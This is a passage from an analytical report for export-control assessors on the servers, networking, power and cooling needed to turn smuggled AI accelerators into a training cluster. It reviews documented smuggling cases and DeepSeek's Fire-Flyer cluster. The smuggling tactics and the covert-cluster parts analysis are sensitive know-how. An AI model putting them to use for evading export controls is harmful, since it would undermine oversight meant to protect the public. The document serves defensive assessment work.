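# Networking, server and power hardware needed to turn smuggled AI chips into a training cluster

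## What a training cluster contains besides its accelerators

A training cluster is a group of computers that work together to train one AI model. Accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic with fast memory attached, do most of the calculating. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). The cluster also contains servers, switches, cables, storage, power supplies and cooling equipment.

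The United States restricts exports of advanced accelerators to China, but many reach China anyway. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Analysts convert other chips by dividing their peak operations per second at 8-bit precision by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. This measure excludes memory and network links, so two stocks of chips with the same figure can differ a lot in what they could train.

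Anyone assessing a stock of missing accelerators, such as an export-control officer, an analyst or an inspector under an international agreement, needs to know whether someone could turn it into a working training cluster. A count of the missing chips overstates the danger if nobody could. If the rest of the equipment is easy to get, controls on chips are the only obstacle. This question applies specifically to training, because a single diverted server is already useful for running a finished model. Nvidia has published benchmarks of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on eight accelerators.

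Suppose 16,384 accelerators are missing, enough for 2,048 servers with eight each. Meta used about that many H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024. By late 2026 this is a small stock. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter alone, and 16,384 H100s are less than one percent of that.

Smuggled chips are still enough to matter if they work together. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), published by the chip newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that labs get about 40% of an H100's peak 16-bit speed on very large training runs. At that rate, 16,384 H100s perform 10^24 operations in about 43 hours, while a single server of eight would take ten years.

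### Why the accelerators must exchange data

*The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an open guide to training on GPU clusters, describes training as a repeated cycle of three steps: a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions; a backward pass, which computes the gradients; and an update of the parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Each parameter has its own gradient, which indicates how the model's error would change if that parameter moved a little, and so which way to move it. A model with 405 billion parameters therefore has 405 billion gradients, with new values at every update.

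Training a large model requires a network because the model doesn't fit on one chip. Training usually takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for the running averages that guide the update. In the *Playbook*'s table, a model with 7 billion parameters needs 112 GB, more than the 80 GB on an H100. One with 405 billion needs 6,480 GB, which would fill 81 H100s, not counting intermediate results.

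Engineers divide the work in three main ways, and each loads the links differently. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) works through all three for a small model of 128 million parameters on eight GPUs.

In data parallelism, every accelerator holds a copy of the model and processes different text. The accelerators combine their gradients only once per update, before applying it, to keep the copies identical. They use an operation called AllReduce, which sums the gradients from all accelerators and returns the total to each. In the common ring version, each of *p* accelerators sends 2(*p* − 1)/*p* times the size of the gradients. For the small model, that means sending 448 MB for 256 MB of gradients.

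Pipeline parallelism divides the model into consecutive groups of layers, one group per accelerator. Each accelerator sends its activations (the intermediate results for the text being processed) to the next one, which sends back gradients of the same size. In the small model, about 50 MB crosses each boundary during a forward pass of some 240 milliseconds, and another 50 MB during a backward pass of 480 milliseconds. This is a light load for the network, but the later stages sit idle until the data arrives.

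Tensor parallelism is the most demanding on the network because it splits the calculations inside each layer, so the accelerators must merge partial results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. In the small model, this requires an AllReduce over 50 MB every 1.5 milliseconds, and each accelerator sends about 88 MB each time. A network port of 400 gigabits per second, the usual size for an H100, would need nearly 1.8 milliseconds to send that, longer than the calculation itself. NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs, carries about 450 gigabytes per second in each direction on an H100 and would need 0.2 milliseconds. On an H100, the network port would probably lag further behind the calculation, because Avesani and colleagues timed the calculation on an L40S, a slower chip.

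Large runs combine tensor, pipeline and data parallelism, which *Photonic Rails in ML Datacenters* (2025) gives as the rule of thumb above 1,024 GPUs. According to Patel and Nishball, companies generally keep tensor parallelism inside the server, run pipeline parallelism between servers in the same well-connected group, and use the slower links between groups for data parallelism.

If the 16,384 accelerators train a 405-billion-parameter model, with each copy split eight ways by tensor parallelism and sixteen ways by pipeline parallelism, one copy occupies 128 accelerators and 128 copies run side by side. Each accelerator holds about 3.2 billion parameters and has to send roughly 12.6 GB of gradient data at every update. This takes a quarter of a second through a 400-gigabit port, but would take ten seconds through a 10-gigabit port. A training run has hundreds of thousands of updates.

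Average traffic understates the network capacity a cluster needs, because the accelerators compute for some milliseconds, then all send data at once at close to the full speed of the link, then stop sending. Each update needs gradients from every copy of the model, so a few slow machines hold up all 2,048.

### From the chip to the building

The smallest unit is the chip with its memory, which holds the parameters close to the circuits that use them. The manufacturer mounts the chip and memory on a module or card, which brings in power and carries their connections. Usually eight modules go on a baseboard, which also holds the switch chips that link them.

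The server around the baseboard contains the ordinary processors (CPUs) that start programs and prepare data, main memory, solid-state drives, network cards, power supplies and fans. Patel and Nishball estimate that these other parts draw about 575 watts per GPU in an H100 server, compared with 700 watts for the GPU itself. A rack is the frame that holds the servers and supplies them with power and, in newer designs, coolant.

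Two networks carry the training traffic. The scale-up network joins the accelerators within one server or rack through very fast links such as NVLink. The scale-out network joins the servers into a cluster using network cards, cables and switches (devices that pass data between connected machines). Copper cables cover only a few metres, so longer links use fibre with optical transceivers, plug-in modules at each end that convert electrical signals to light and back.

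The scale-out network runs on either InfiniBand, a specialised standard from supercomputing, or Ethernet, the ordinary data-centre standard, with an extension called RoCE. Both let a network card read and write another machine's memory directly, without the operating system copying the data. Nvidia's H100 systems and its newer racks both have one scale-out network card per GPU (Patel and Nishball, 2024, *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman*). A larger stock of accelerators therefore needs more network parts, however fast the links inside each server or rack are.

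Storage and management have their own networks. The storage network brings in training data and takes away checkpoints, the saved copies of the model from which a run restarts after a fault. Nvidia's *Network Fabrics*, part of a design guide for clusters of up to 512 eight-GPU servers, specifies more than 40 gigabytes per second of storage traffic per server. An "in-band" management network gives users and scheduling software access to the servers. An "out-of-band" network connects to a small separate controller in each server, switch and power unit, so that staff can deal with a machine that no longer responds. Its server ports run at only 1 gigabit per second, so it is unlikely to delay anyone building a cluster.

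A training cluster also needs power and cooling equipment. Transformers and switchgear bring electricity from the grid to the racks, and power supplies convert it to the low-voltage direct current that the boards use. Nearly all of the electricity turns into heat, which fans or pumped liquid must carry out of the building.

### Card, module or rack

Accelerators come on the market in three forms, and the form decides how many of these layers a buyer still has to find.

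| Form | What the buyer gets | Fast links | What the buyer still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe card | One accelerator on a standard expansion card | None, or a bridge between two or four cards | Servers with suitable slots, scale-out network, power, cooling |
| SXM module on a baseboard | Usually eight modules on one board, often inside a finished server | Among all eight | A matching server if the board comes alone, scale-out network, power, cooling |
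| Rack-scale system, such as the NVL72 | 72 accelerators with CPUs, switches, cabling and power shelves | Among all 72 | Scale-out network, a building with enough power and liquid cooling |

Nvidia sells the H200 both as a card and as an SXM module. By Nvidia's specifications, the card is about 16% slower in AI arithmetic, draws up to 600 watts instead of 700, and has a simple air cooler. It fits many ordinary servers. A bridge connects cards at the full NVLink speed of 900 gigabytes per second, but only within a group of two or four. Other traffic between cards in the server uses PCI Express, the general-purpose connection for expansion cards, at 128 gigabytes per second and often over paths shared with other devices. Cards are therefore the easiest form to house but the least suited to eight-way tensor parallelism.

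An SXM module works only on a matching baseboard. Nvidia continues to use this format and offers its newest generation, Rubin, on an eight-module board. Rubin's preliminary NVLink bandwidth is 3.6 terabytes per second per GPU, four times the H200's.

A rack-scale system is sold as a whole rack. Nvidia's *Hardware*, the documentation for the GB200 version of the NVL72, lists 18 compute trays with four GPUs and two CPUs each, nine trays of NVLink switches, a copper cable backplane, power shelves that feed a shared metal bar at about 50 volts, and coolant pipes. Patel and Nishball count 5,184 copper cables in the backplane. The rack draws about 120 kilowatts, and its successor, the GB300, up to 142, according to Nvidia's *System Hardware & Components*. Because the switches are in separate trays, someone who obtains a single compute tray gets four GPUs without the switches that linked them.

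Rack-scale designs are spreading. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes Nvidia's second generation of them and competing racks from Amazon, AMD and Google. The 16,384 accelerators in the example would fill about 228 NVL72 racks, but they may not be in racks, or even in servers. The think tank CNAS (2025) found both GPU servers and loose cards for sale on Chinese online marketplaces.

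### Who refuses to sell

How hard it is to get the other hardware depends heavily on which governments are trying to withhold it. Under national export controls, one state forbids its suppliers to sell certain goods to certain buyers. Buyers may evade the ban by diversion, which means sending the goods to a destination or user other than the one they declared. Companies in other countries may be free to sell equivalents, and the restricted country can use whatever its own industry makes. A cluster builder there might have to smuggle the accelerators but could buy much of the rest openly.

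An international agreement that the supplier states enforce together would change this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes one led by the United States and China. Members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, an amount the example cluster could perform in under two days. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites. If the example cluster's 16,384 accelerators are H100s, they number 1,024 times that limit.

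Under an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues outline, the builder would have to buy equipment covertly, hiding its true user from the authorities who restrict or monitor it, because the main makers of servers and switches would be subject to governments that want to find the cluster. No such agreement is in force, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for one does not yet exist. The export controls in their outline cover AI chips and the inputs for making them. Whether switches or transceivers would be worth monitoring too depends on how easily a builder could get them unnoticed.

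### The order of the assessment

An assessor can save work by taking the steps in order, because the answer to an early step may settle a later one. For example, if complete servers went missing, the assessor does not need to ask whether loose modules could be built into servers.

1. Establish the form in which the accelerators left the supply chain.
2. Check whether loose accelerators can go into servers, and who could do the work.
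3. Count the switches, cables and optical transceivers that 2,048 servers need.
4. Find out who makes those parts and which of them governments control.
5. Work out the power and cooling equipment.
6. Test whether a weaker network would be enough, given training methods that communicate less.
7. Judge whether the operators could keep the cluster running as parts fail.
8. Rank the parts by how hard they are to obtain covertly, and decide which purchases to watch.

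## Establish the form in which the missing accelerators left the supply chain

The assessor first needs to find out whether the 16,384 missing accelerators left as complete servers or as parts. If they left in 2,048 complete servers, the baseboards, power supplies and usually the network cards came with them, so the operator mainly needs switches, cables and a suitable building. If they left as baseboards, the operator also needs 2,048 matching servers, with a network card for each accelerator.

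Officials and reporters often call all of these goods "chips" or "GPUs", which hides the difference between them. The Department of Justice's December 2025 press release on the investigation Operation Gatekeeper, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, describes at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs. The news site The Wire China reviewed the court documents, and the orders it describes were for baseboards carrying eight GPUs each.

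### Clues to the form

The supplier's order records show the form in which the accelerators left, if the assessor can get them. If not, the chip model narrows the possibilities. Nvidia sells the H100 and H200 both as cards and as SXM modules, but it doesn't sell the B200 or B300 as an ordinary expansion card. A report of missing B200s therefore almost always refers to baseboards, servers or racks.

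Price also helps distinguish baseboards from complete servers. According to The Wire China, the buyer in Operation Gatekeeper paid the computer maker Lenovo $10.8 million for 60 H100 baseboards, or $180,000 each, and later ordered 300 more boards with H100s and H200s for $55.6 million, or about $185,000 each. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that a dealer in a California case from about the same period ordered 27 complete servers for about $7.6 million, or about $281,000 each. An invoice near $180,000 per eight GPUs of that generation therefore suggests boards, and one near $280,000 suggests servers. The comparison is rough because the reports don't give the type or number of GPUs in the 27 servers.

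Licensing paperwork can also help, because the United States gives each controlled product a classification number. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), a Commerce Department agent's affidavit in the Gatekeeper investigation, lists a loose A100 module under 3A090, baseboards under 4A090 and Supermicro servers with A100 baseboards under 5A002. It also lists H100 and H200 "GPUs" under 4A090, so the number doesn't always distinguish a GPU from a baseboard. The number is also little use if the exporter lies, and O'Neill alleges that the exporters in this case declared their goods as adapters or "contactor controllers".

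Freight records may still be useful when the declared contents are false. The logistics company that O'Neill's colleagues interviewed received orders that listed the number of pallets, their weight and their dimensions, but didn't describe the goods. A complete server is much heavier and bulkier than a baseboard, so these figures could rule out one or the other.

### Cases involving complete servers

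Most of what follows is allegation. An indictment or criminal complaint sets out what prosecutors believe they can prove. A guilty plea leads to a conviction without a trial, but it establishes only what that defendant admitted. Guilty pleas support part of the account in the Supermicro and Gatekeeper cases.

The largest case concerns servers made by the American manufacturer Supermicro. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, and an outside broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025, claiming that it would use them itself. Prosecutors allege that a logistics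 firm then repacked servers and sent them on to China. They allege that at least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025, the only period for which they give a firm minimum.

Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion into about 80,000 accelerators, half of them B200s. At the same average price, $510 million would buy about 16,300, so a few weeks of alleged shipments could have supplied almost exactly enough accelerators for the example cluster. The true number is probably somewhat lower if most of those servers held B200s, which cost more than H100s.

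The alleged cover-up also suggests that the accelerators left as complete servers. Prosecutors say the group set up thousands of non-working replicas for auditors to see after the real machines had gone. An inspector who only reads labels and serial numbers could mistake the replicas for the real machines, but switching on a random sample would expose them.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, and will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Ron Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Sun's plea does not establish that Liaw is guilty or that all $2.5 billion worth of servers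 reached China. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, and the company says its current top managers did not know about the diversion (Constantin, 2026).

The dealer that ordered the 27 servers is EarthMade Computer, a California company. Federal agents arrested its owner, Greg Lui, on 1 October 2026 on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Prosecutors allege that he and others sent the servers through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, using false documents about the buyers. Kovar reports that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months of 2024. If every server cost as much as the 27 did and held eight GPUs, $300 million would cover roughly 1,070 servers and 8,500 accelerators, about half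 the number of accelerators in the example.

Kovar notes that EarthMade also appears to resell Nvidia network switches. The reported charges concern only servers, but an assessor with access to a dealer's accounts should check whether the customers who bought the servers also bought switches.

In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two Supermicro sales managers. Eight face charges over the export of servers with Nvidia's B300 GPUs, and the ninth over money taken from a distributor (Taipei Times, 2026). The charges in the export case are breach of trust and document forgery. Prosecutors allege that the group ordered 130 Supermicro servers for a data centre in Taiwan and sent 74 of them to Chinese buyers. Fifty went through Indonesia, 16 directly to China and eight through Japan and Hong Kong, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over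 AI server exports to China* (2026). Taiwanese customs stopped the other 56. With the usual eight GPUs per server, the 74 servers would have held 592 GPUs.

The case is small next to the example, but it gives the assessor a useful test, which is to compare the order with the site's electricity supply. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) describes a rule that Nvidia and Supermicro staff must visit the site and check the intended use if a customer orders more than eight servers. The data centre named in the paperwork had too little power and bandwidth for 130 servers, which would have been a reason to refuse the order. Prosecutors say the defendants knew about the shortfall and told Nvidia that the check was complete. The value of the goods is not public, though prosecutors say one suspect, who is still at large, made more than $21.2 million from the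 74 servers.

Some buyers tried to get complete servers and failed. The Department of Justice has charged a Chinese national and two Americans, Zheng, Kelly and English, over attempted purchases in the name of companies in Thailand. According to The Daily Signal, they tried to order 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of them with restricted chips. That deal stalled, and a later attempt to buy 500 servers also failed. Nvidia and Supermicro had alerted the authorities.

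### Cases involving baseboards and separate GPUs

Operation Gatekeeper is the best-documented case of accelerators leaving the supply chain without servers. Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Wire China reports that Hsu had agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for about $160 million. Lenovo says he lied about who would use them.

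Much less than that reached China. The first 60 boards, with 480 GPUs, travelled through Singapore and Hong Kong to a buyer in Shenzhen. Agents detained the first part of the 300-board order in Atlanta in February 2025. CyberScoop also describes the seized goods as baseboards. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI counts 1,776 GPUs as having arrived, which equals 222 full baseboards, or about a ninth of what the example requires.

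Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, had pleaded not guilty by early 2026 and were awaiting a jury trial. Prosecutors accuse Gong of having workers relabel GPUs in warehouses near New York before export. The goods that O'Neill lists in the complaint against Gong include baseboards, loose A100 modules and a few types of complete Supermicro server, so the same network may have handled accelerators in several forms. An assessor who identifies the form of one shipment should not assume that the rest of the missing stock took the same form.

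Baseboards are useful only with matching servers. The charges against Yuan suggest that the buyers had someone nearby who could help them get these. He ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing company that builds data centres for Alibaba, Tencent and other large Chinese firms. Prosecutors allege that he organised a team, including employees of his company, to inspect boards that the agents had secretly seized, but not that his company installed any.

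Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes of this size probably can't supply clusters of 100,000 GPUs or more for the most advanced models. He thought they might still supply research institutes, or military users who run simulations on smaller clusters.

The Alabama case is smaller and involves a greater mix of hardware. In November 2025, US prosecutors charged four people over shipments worth about $3.89 million in total. OODA Loop's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* identifies the alleged leader as Brian Raymond, founder of the Alabama company Bitworks. The shipments allegedly included supercomputers from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and 400 A100s, which Epoch AI rates at 126 H100-equivalents. The supercomputers were complete systems, but the A100s could have been cards or modules.

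### Press reports on Megaspeed and DeepSeek

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported Nvidia hardware with at least 136,000 GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. When Nvidia listed what was at the company's sites, it found servers and racks with the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs. The two counts differ by about 50,000 GPUs, worth perhaps $1.7 billion. Nobody has shown that the missing hardware went to China, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none of it did.

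The other account concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek had received servers with Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. According to the report, people took the servers apart abroad and rebuilt them in China. They reportedly preferred eight-chip servers, which makes sense because a rack like the NVL72 has thousands of cables, depends on liquid cooling, and would be much harder to reassemble.

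Nvidia disputed the report, saying it had seen no evidence of data centres set up to deceive it and then dismantled and rebuilt elsewhere. It called such smuggling far-fetched but said it would follow up any tip. A few months later, The Wire China notes, Reuters quoted an unnamed senior US official who said DeepSeek may have trained its latest model on Blackwell chips. That would support the claim that DeepSeek had the chips, but not the account of how they arrived.

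If The Information is right, finding loose parts at a border doesn't prove that the buyer lacks servers. The parts of a dismantled server already fit together, so the buyer needs technicians and time to reassemble it but few new components. The assessor should look for the rest of the server in other shipments before concluding that the buyer still needs to obtain it.

The table compares the cases. The accelerator counts for EarthMade, Taiwan and the failed Thai orders assume eight GPUs per server.

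| Case | Form | Reported value | Approximate accelerators | Legal status, latest reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | Complete servers | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million allegedly diverted in a few weeks | 80,000 bought | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang has not appeared |
| EarthMade | Complete servers | Over $300 million | 8,500 | Lui charged and arrested, October 2026 |
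| Taiwan | Complete servers | Not public | 592 exported, 448 stopped | Nine people indicted, August 2026 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Complete servers, never delivered | About $170 million for the 750-server order | 4,800 with restricted chips | All three charged |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Mostly baseboards | $160 million, including attempts | 7,000 ordered, 1,776 reached China | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty |
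| Alabama | A100s of unknown form, and HPE supercomputers | $3.89 million | 400 A100s, plus those in the supercomputers | Four people charged, November 2025 |
| Megaspeed | Servers and racks | About $1.7 billion | 50,000 unaccounted for | Press investigation |
| DeepSeek | Servers taken apart and rebuilt | Not public | Not public | Press report, disputed by Nvidia |

### The share that left as complete systems

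Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents draws on many of these cases. The researchers calculated the number in two ways, from the exporting side and from the Chinese market, and combined the results. They are 90% confident in the range around the median.

For the exporting side, the researchers listed the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had been diverted or gone missing in 2024 and 2025. The total was about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that left the legal supply chain without reaching China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. Their central guess is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, with a range of 10% to 80%. This gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

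The estimate for the Chinese market multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. It assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, mostly with annual sales of between about 200 and 12,000 chips. It also includes an allowance for buyers who avoid these sellers. The median is 700,000.

The final estimate blends the two and gives more weight to the exporting side, because its evidence includes indictments with specific quantities. Two earlier estimates are lower, but their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's. CNAS estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

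The case list gives more detail on form than the final estimate does. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips, or 83%, and both concern complete servers or racks. Their share is about 89% in H100-equivalents, because many of their chips are from the newer Blackwell generation. The form of most of the other 27,000 chips is unclear from the list, though the 1,776 from Hao Global were on baseboards. If all the rest were in servers, about 99% of the chips would have been in complete systems.

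The 83% depends heavily on two unproven allegations. Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers went to China. If the true figure is at the low end, about 40,000 chips, and Megaspeed diverted nothing, the total falls to 67,000 chips. Complete Supermicro servers would still account for 60% of that total, even if every other chip on the list was shipped loose.

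A more serious weakness is that large server orders are probably easier to detect than small lots of cards. A manufacturer may inspect the buyer's site, and an auditor can notice a missing server. Epoch AI's list includes a student with six A100s and a merchant in Shenzhen with 60, and many similar sales have surely gone unnoticed, so the list would exaggerate the share of complete servers. But it would take thousands of such sales to equal the Supermicro case. The list also omits the EarthMade case, which prosecutors made public five months after Epoch AI published and which adds more complete servers from 2023 and 2024.

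Market evidence provides a partial check, because it doesn't depend on investigators catching anyone. CNAS found about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and about 400 per card listing on Chinese online marketplaces. Card listings would therefore have to outnumber server listings three to one to offer as many GPUs in total. But these figures measure what sellers claimed to have. Several sellers may have advertised the same stock, and some may have had nothing to deliver.

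In mid-2025 the Financial Times reported that smugglers had moved more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in about three months. It described the B200 as the most sought-after and widely available model, and mentioned servers from Supermicro, Dell and Asus. Epoch AI points out that some of these may be the same machines as in the Supermicro indictment, so adding the two sources' totals could count some machines twice.

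### How well the picture of loose accelerators fits

Most of the accelerators in the known smuggling cases were in complete servers. The common picture of loose chips fits only the cards on online marketplaces, the A100 modules that O'Neill lists and, to some extent, the Gatekeeper baseboards, which still had the links between their GPUs but no servers around them.

For a stock as large as 16,384 accelerators, the assessor should therefore assume that they left in complete servers unless the invoices or freight records indicate that they left as boards. If they left in complete servers, the operator already has the parts most specific to these accelerators.

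None of these accounts shows whether or how the buyers networked the servers. Many purchases were too small for a large training cluster. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, enough to fill 25 to 38 servers. A national total of 660,000 H100-equivalents could be spread over thousands of such buyers, many of them running finished models on a few machines. Even the $510 million of Supermicro servers, about the right number for the example, may not have gone to one place. Prosecutors say the scheme worked through a network of brokers, and the Department of Justice's announcement doesn't identify the final customers.

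## Check whether loose accelerators can be built into servers

If the records show that the accelerators left without servers, the assessor needs to work out which parts the operator still lacks. PCIe cards and baseboards that still carry their modules need servers, which many companies know how to build. Loose SXM modules are far harder to use because they need baseboards with Nvidia's switch chips, and Nvidia supplies those boards with the modules already attached. Compute trays from a rack-scale system need even more hardware that only Nvidia's suppliers make.

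### What the accelerators lose without NVLink

Accelerators in one server can always exchange data through PCI Express, but NVLink is 7 to 14 times as fast. The table gives peak speeds per accelerator in gigabytes per second, counting both directions.

| Accelerator | NVLink | PCI Express, 16 lanes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 300 | 32 (version 3.0) | 9 |
| A100 | 600 | 64 (version 4.0) | 9 |
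| H100, H200 | 900 | 128 (version 5.0) | 7 |
| B200 | 1,800 | 128 (version 5.0) | 14 |
| Rubin | 3,600 | 256 (version 6.0) | 14 |

The NVLink speeds for the H100 and later chips come from Nvidia, which describes Rubin's as preliminary. The V100 and A100 speeds come from a reseller's page, Advanced HPC's *NVLink & NVLink Switch*. The B200 has twice the NVLink speed of the H100 but the same PCI Express speed, so it loses more without NVLink.

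The loss slows tensor parallelism most, because the next calculation usually can't start until the accelerators have merged the results of the last one. In data parallelism, they can send many of their gradients while the backward pass is still running. In the small model that Avesani and colleagues measured, the GPUs had to exchange data after every 1.5 milliseconds of calculation. Each exchange would take 0.2 milliseconds over an H100's NVLink. Over PCI Express 5.0, it would take about 1.4 milliseconds even if every GPU could use the connection's full speed at once, so the GPUs would spend nearly half their time waiting. With PCI Express 4.0, they would wait about two-thirds of the time.

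Bridges between cards solve part of the problem. Two bridged cards can share a layer at NVLink speed, but a model with 405 billion parameters then needs many more pipeline stages. One copy on 128 accelerators would have 64 stages with bridged pairs, or 32 with bridged groups of four, compared with 16 in the earlier example. With more stages, the later ones wait longer for their first data, and each copy has to process more text per update to offset that idle time.

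### PCIe cards

An operator with 16,384 PCIe cards needs 2,048 servers with eight suitable slots each, or 4,096 servers with four. Some servers also need risers, which are small boards or cables that connect a card to the motherboard. The power supplies must match the cards. Eight H200 cards alone draw up to 4.8 kilowatts. The cards have no fans, so the server must blow enough air through them. None of this hardware is specific to AI training, and makers of ordinary servers can supply it.

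*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, describes Fire-Flyer 2, a cluster of about 10,000 A100 PCIe cards, in detail. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that later founded DeepSeek, built it in 2021, a year before the United States restricted exports of the A100 to China. The hardware was legal to buy, but an operator with a stock of smuggled loose cards would face many of the same technical problems.

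### How Fire-Flyer 2 works

Each server holds eight cards connected directly to two AMD processors. All eight share one 200-gigabit InfiniBand network card, while Nvidia's eight-GPU server of that generation, the DGX A100, has nine. The designers left out NVLink at first because most of the models they expected to train had fewer than a billion parameters and needed little memory.

About 1,250 of these servers are split between two zones. Each zone has its own full-speed network, and only a few links connect the two. The scheduling software lets at most one job run across both zones at a time, and arranges that job so that only one pair of servers communicates across the zones. Storage traffic uses the same network as training. The design needs 122 switches, whereas An and colleagues calculate that an equivalent DGX cluster would need 1,320.

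The engineers wrote their own software, HFReduce, to combine gradients without NVLink. Nvidia's standard library, NCCL, can pass the gradients around a ring of GPUs. In a ring of *n* GPUs without NVLink, every unit of data takes up (2*n* − 1)/*n* units of PCI Express capacity, or almost two. HFReduce needs only one, because it works through the server's main memory:

1. Each GPU copies its gradients to main memory.
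2. The server's processors add the eight sets together.
3. The servers exchange and add up these sums over the network.
4. The processors send the total back to every GPU.

The GPUs can keep calculating during the copying, because separate circuits on the chip handle it. In tests with 186 MiB of data on 16 to 1,440 GPUs, HFReduce moved 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes per second between servers, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 for NCCL. NCCL was slow partly because the AMD processors lacked a feature that speeds up transfers between GPUs and network cards, so HFReduce's advantage might be smaller on other processors.

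When large language models became the main use, the engineers added bridges that join the cards in pairs at 600 gigabytes per second. This made two-way tensor parallelism practical and raised HFReduce's speed to more than 10 gigabytes per second. They also assigned the eight GPUs in each server to different copies of the model, so that the GPUs would use the single network card at different times during pipeline parallelism. The bridges made the hardware less reliable. NVLink errors, mostly from the bridges, made up 43% of the GPU error messages the cluster logged in a year.

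The cluster trained models of moderate size well. When the engineers went from 64 GPUs to 512 on a 13-billion-parameter model, the time per update fell from 64.1 to 9.7 seconds. Perfect scaling would make updates eight times as fast, so this is about 82% of the ideal, although An and colleagues give 91%. For a 16-billion-parameter model, they report 93% when going from 40 GPUs to 320, and 76% when going to 640.

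An and colleagues conclude that their servers delivered about 80% of the DGX A100's performance at 60% of the cost, counting the servers alone. With the network included, their cluster cost about half as much as the DGX equivalent, and nearly a third of that saving came from the smaller network. Their servers drew 2,500 watts each in a training test, compared with 4,200 for a DGX.

The 80% figure calls for more caution because it comes from a test of how fast each GPU multiplies matrices, which involves no communication between GPUs. An and colleagues don't compare the two designs on the same large model, where the missing links would matter most.

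### What later models would change

Llama 3.1 405B is about 25 to 30 times as large as the models in the Fire-Flyer tests. Larger models need more tensor parallelism or more pipeline stages, but the cards can do fast tensor parallelism only in pairs.

Many newer models also use mixture of experts, a design that sends each piece of text to only a few of the model's many sub-networks, or experts. This reduces calculation, but when the experts are on different accelerators, the accelerators must constantly send pieces of text to one another. The 16-billion-parameter model in the tests was a small example. For larger ones, An and colleagues planned servers with one network card per GPU, like Nvidia's H100 systems. A cluster of 16,384 GPUs would then need 16,384 network cards instead of 2,048, which would remove much of the saving.

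An and colleagues note that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also moved from PCIe cards in an earlier cluster to a DGX-like design for its language-model cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs. DeepSeek itself trained its V3 model on H800s, which are SXM modules with reduced NVLink speed.

An operator with 16,384 modern cards could therefore probably train a mid-sized model efficiently, and a very large one with substantial losses in efficiency. Developing the software would require skilled people. An and colleagues credit several dozen in-house developers. But a later operator could build on DeepSeek's published methods and its open-source scheduling platform.

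### Baseboards that still carry their modules

A baseboard with its eight modules attached already has the most specialised links. *HGX Form Factor Specification* (Norton and Ober, 2022) explains what the server around it must provide. Norton and Ober wrote it for Nvidia, which calls its multi-GPU boards HGX, and published it through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs.

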